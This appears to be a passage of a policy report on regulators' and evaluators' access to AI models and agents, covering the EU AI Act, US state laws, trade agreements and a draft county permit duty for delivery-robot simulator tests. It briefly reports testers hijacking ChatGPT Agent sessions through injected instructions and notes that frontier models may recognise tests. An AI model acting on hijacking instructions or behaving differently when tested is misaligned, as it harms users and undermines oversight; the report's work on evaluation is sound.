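The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models than national authorities have over high-risk systems. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, without first finding that information insufficient. The Commission may request access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

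In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* set out how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for weights, source code and everything the provider's own employees can use. It can specify the speed and capacity of the connection. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's queries, which removes much of the risk that a developer learns the test questions from its own server logs.

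The list also includes access to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. This is the closest the regulation comes to the simulator functions Bramblett and colleagues need, which reset an agent or return it to an earlier situation. The Commission could probably use this access to test whether an agent behaves differently after 50 messages than after one, starting from the same saved point each time.

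Independent experts can do the work on the Commission's behalf. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may make the people who know the models best harder to appoint, because many of the most experienced evaluators have worked under contract with developers, as Apollo Research did with OpenAI.

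### How the EU rules treat secrets

Since August 2025, *Article 78* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has required everyone who applies the Act to protect the trade secrets they learn, including source code. It also limits authorities to the data they strictly need, and requires them to secure that data and delete it when they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a wider pattern in the rules for general-purpose models, where more sensitive information goes to fewer people. For example, authorities get confidential documentation, while the public gets a summary of the training content.

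Confidentiality therefore limits what a regulator can pass on more than what it can see. Companies can still cause delay by claiming that too much of their information is confidential. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warned that developers could impede the Act's transparency duties by calling basic functions proprietary. The July regulation partly addresses this problem when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can then set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and supply a redacted version. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. A county could easily adopt the same rule.

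### What the code of practice adds

The AI Act does not give private evaluators a right of access. The nearest equivalent is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, a set of commitments that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, not AI systems, so it would not apply to a delivery robot. The code is also voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

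Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They are exempt if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they have made reasonable efforts to find a suitable evaluator and failed (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evaluators should get adequate access, for example to activations, chains of thought and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

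These are examples, and the general standard is vaguer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. It may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They propose a level of access for each:

| Level | Access to the model | Other information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
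| AL2, state of the art | Some internals, such as probabilities | Substantial | Large improvements in capability |
| AL3, more innovative | White-box, including further training | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or results that decide whether to release a model |

The scheme would make contracts easier to compare. But it suggests that a signatory could offer only black-box access and call it appropriate, although the code's examples include much deeper access.

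### Disclosure without testing in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

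None of this requires a company to let anyone test its model. As written, the law could be satisfied by a developer that used no outside evaluators and said so. Developers can also redact trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which gives it some power to punish false statements, but the law gives officials no right to rerun the tests if they doubt a report.

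California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law and doesn't require outside testing either. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

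President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In December 2025, he issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

Federal agencies also have general powers to investigate. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving customers, and the road safety regulator can demand information about a possible defect in a car. These powers help after something has gone wrong, but they don't create a routine test before release.

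A delivery robot is far below the thresholds in the state AI laws, so a county would have to rely on its own powers. Florida law allows delivery robots on pavements but lets counties regulate the robots' safe operation. Miami-Dade could probably make a simulator test part of such a regulation, though a maker might argue in court that a very demanding test amounted to a ban.

### Source code in trade agreements

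Trade agreements can limit demands for source code when the software's owner is foreign. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) prohibits each government from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software or products containing that software. The ban protects owners from the other two countries, so it might affect a Florida county that licensed a Canadian company's robots, but not one that licensed a Californian company's.

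Under an exception in the same article, regulators and courts can require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A regulator investigating a blocked ambulance could therefore ask for the code. A rule requiring every maker to deposit its code before selling anything would be much harder to defend, because it is not tied to a specific inquiry. The agreement's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect human life or health, might still allow it.

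Other agreements draw the line differently:

| Agreement | What it protects | Room for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | Specific investigations, inspections and similar proceedings |
| Trans-Pacific partnership (CPTPP) | Source code of mass-market software | The ban doesn't cover software for critical infrastructure, and governments can require changes to code that breaks their laws |
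| EU–UK trade agreement | Source code | Courts, competition authorities, some online safety regulation, and certification under the general exceptions |

In October 2023, the US withdrew its support for source-code rules in the World Trade Organization's talks on digital trade, partly to leave room to regulate technology companies.

None of these provisions mentions simulators or model weights. A compiled program isn't source code, and a list of instructions isn't an algorithm in any ordinary sense. A duty to let an assessor question an agent should therefore be easier to reconcile with the agreements than a duty to hand over code. It is less clear whether the provisions cover weights. The EU's July regulation lists weights separately from source code, which suggests that the drafters considered them different, but a trade tribunal would not have to follow an EU definition.

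### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

In practice, most access comes from voluntary agreements. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models with the developers' consent. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given both institutes versions of its models without safeguards, and details of how the safeguards worked.

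OpenAI gave the American centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on the user's behalf. Its testers found two new security flaws. They could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining these flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that outsiders can find serious faults in an agent by testing it, and that a willing developer can act on the results quickly.

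Private evaluators often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that many still receive only black-box access, little verifiable technical information, and days instead of weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the code of practice. Access has improved in some cases, with evaluators given chains of thought and more time to test. For evaluators who must wait for the public release, query limits may prevent them from collecting enough results for a statistically significant finding.

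Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers often can't tell whether an evaluator softened or withheld a bad result.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. At lower levels, the auditor depends more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions about safety. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant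 deception by the company.

They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI developers. The leading companies should soon reach AAL-2, which requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so if a law required proof against deception today, nobody would know how to provide it.

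The levels would be useful for simulator tests too. A capability model that an assessor built in the developer's own simulator, from logs the developer supplied, deserves less confidence than one built in an independent simulator and checked on the street. But even the second would be a narrow finding by these standards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because an AI model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, and a test of the finished product can't cover that.

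They also want each audit report to state the conditions under which it remains valid, and to lapse automatically once these no longer hold. For a delivery robot, the conditions could be the software version, the settings and the district where it operates.

The report also recommends an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one for American financial auditors. Its other proposals are legal protection for researchers who test in good faith and audit requirements in public procurement. Several of the report's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, but a legislator should ask whether a cheaper check would answer the same question.

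### Whether any law requires a simulator or a query interface

None of the laws described here requires developers of AI agents in general to provide a simulator or a standard interface for queries. The Commission can order an interface under Article 92 only for general-purpose models, and it decides the details case by case. The implementing regulation doesn't create a common format that an assessor could use with every developer.

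Such duties exist for other technologies. Australian wind farms have to submit simulation models before they can connect to the grid, and European carmakers that rely on virtual tests have to show that their simulators are credible. The best precedent for a standard interface is the diagnostic socket in cars. Since the 1996 model year, US rules have required new cars to have a common socket and set of codes, so that any garage or inspector can read faults in the emissions system with the same equipment. Manufacturers keep their engine software closed. Volkswagen's diesel cars had the socket, but it did not expose the company's emissions fraud.

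### How a legislator could word the duty

A county could attach the duty to its operating permit. The following draft is one way to do it:

1. Within 20 working days of a request, the maker shall give the county's assessor a working copy of the agent as sold, or a connection to one, with its settings and a signed fingerprint of its files.
2. The maker shall list every instruction the agent accepts, including those reserved for its own staff.
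3. The maker shall document the agent's input and command formats, and shall enable the assessor to start the agent from a chosen situation and to clear its memory.
4. The assessor shall choose the scenarios and the simulator. If no independent simulator is suitable, the maker shall lend its own and state its limitations.
5. The maker shall allow at least 3,000 runs for each version and shall not record the assessor's queries.
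6. The assessor shall protect the maker's secrets but may report any danger to the county.
7. The county may have an expert inspect the code or internals if it identifies a safety question that tests of behaviour cannot answer.

The number in the fifth clause comes from applying the 3/n rule to a failure rate of one in 1,000. If each run takes two minutes, 3,000 runs take 100 hours on one copy of the agent, or 10 hours on ten copies.

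The seventh clause deliberately departs from Article 74 by letting the county ask for the code before it has exhausted its tests. The county would have to name a question, such as whether the robot has an unlisted override mode, and explain why behavioural tests can't answer it. A clean team could then inspect the code. If the maker is Canadian or Mexican, tying the inspection to a particular question would also help bring it within the exception in USMCA.

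The maker of an agent that works on a computer would connect it to the assessor's test machine, keep the same version available throughout the test and lift the usual limits on queries. The second clause would need rewording, because an agent that accepts free text has no complete list of instructions. The maker could list the agent's tools and permissions instead.

The permit makes enforcement fairly simple, because the county can refuse or suspend it if the maker misses the deadline, supplies a false list or tests a different version from the one on the street. Inspectors can detect substitution by buying a robot anonymously and repeating some of the tests. The county should choose the laboratory and collect the fee from the maker, so that the laboratory doesn't depend on the maker for its next contract. The European Commission's *Article 75* already requires applicants to pay for pre-market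 assessments supervised by the AI Office.

### Objections from developers

Small companies would object that each county might choose a different simulator, and that connecting to each one takes engineers' time. A state or national standard, perhaps based on the Functional Mock-up Interface, would solve much of this. The law should specify only what the interface has to do and leave the file formats to the standard, which engineers can update more easily. A county could also exempt trials with a few supervised robots.

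A robot could also fail because of a flaw in the simulator or the connection, so its maker should be able to see the failed run and ask for a repeat on a closed street before the county decides. When the Commission considers a fine under the AI Act, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and a similar period would be fair for the maker. If the failure is dangerous, the county can suspend the robots in the meantime.

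Large developers are more likely to raise concerns about security and staffing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could leak information or misuse a model that lacks safeguards, and that a company needs skilled staff to supervise access. They suggest appointing a dedicated contact person and limiting access to what each evaluator needs. These measures seem proportionate for a leading AI company. A robot maker with ten engineers would probably prefer to give the laboratory a sealed copy and let it run the tests without supervision.

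The logs remain the hardest part of the trade-secret objection to answer. The sixth clause protects them by contract, and the law could also require the laboratory to encrypt them. Legislators could limit the laboratory staff's freedom to move to a competitor, to stop them taking know-how with them.

### Objections from those who want deeper access

Apollo Research, and Casper and colleagues, would probably object that the duty requires too little. Companies could present a pass as proof of safety, and legislators might think they had dealt with the problem. This objection is serious for a frontier language model, which may recognise the test. In the EU, the duty would add little to what the Commission can already demand under Article 92.

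The objection is weaker in the United States, where SB 53 and the RAISE Act give nobody a right to test. A guaranteed interface with enough queries would be better than access that a developer can withdraw. The law would have to describe it as a minimum, so that a company could not cite compliance as a reason to refuse further access.

For delivery robots, advocates of deeper access worry that once a county has paid for a simulator and trained its staff, it may be reluctant to use the seventh clause, which costs more and leads to arguments with the maker's lawyers. The county could deal with this by deciding in advance when an inspection becomes compulsory, for instance after two street incidents that the simulator can't reproduce.
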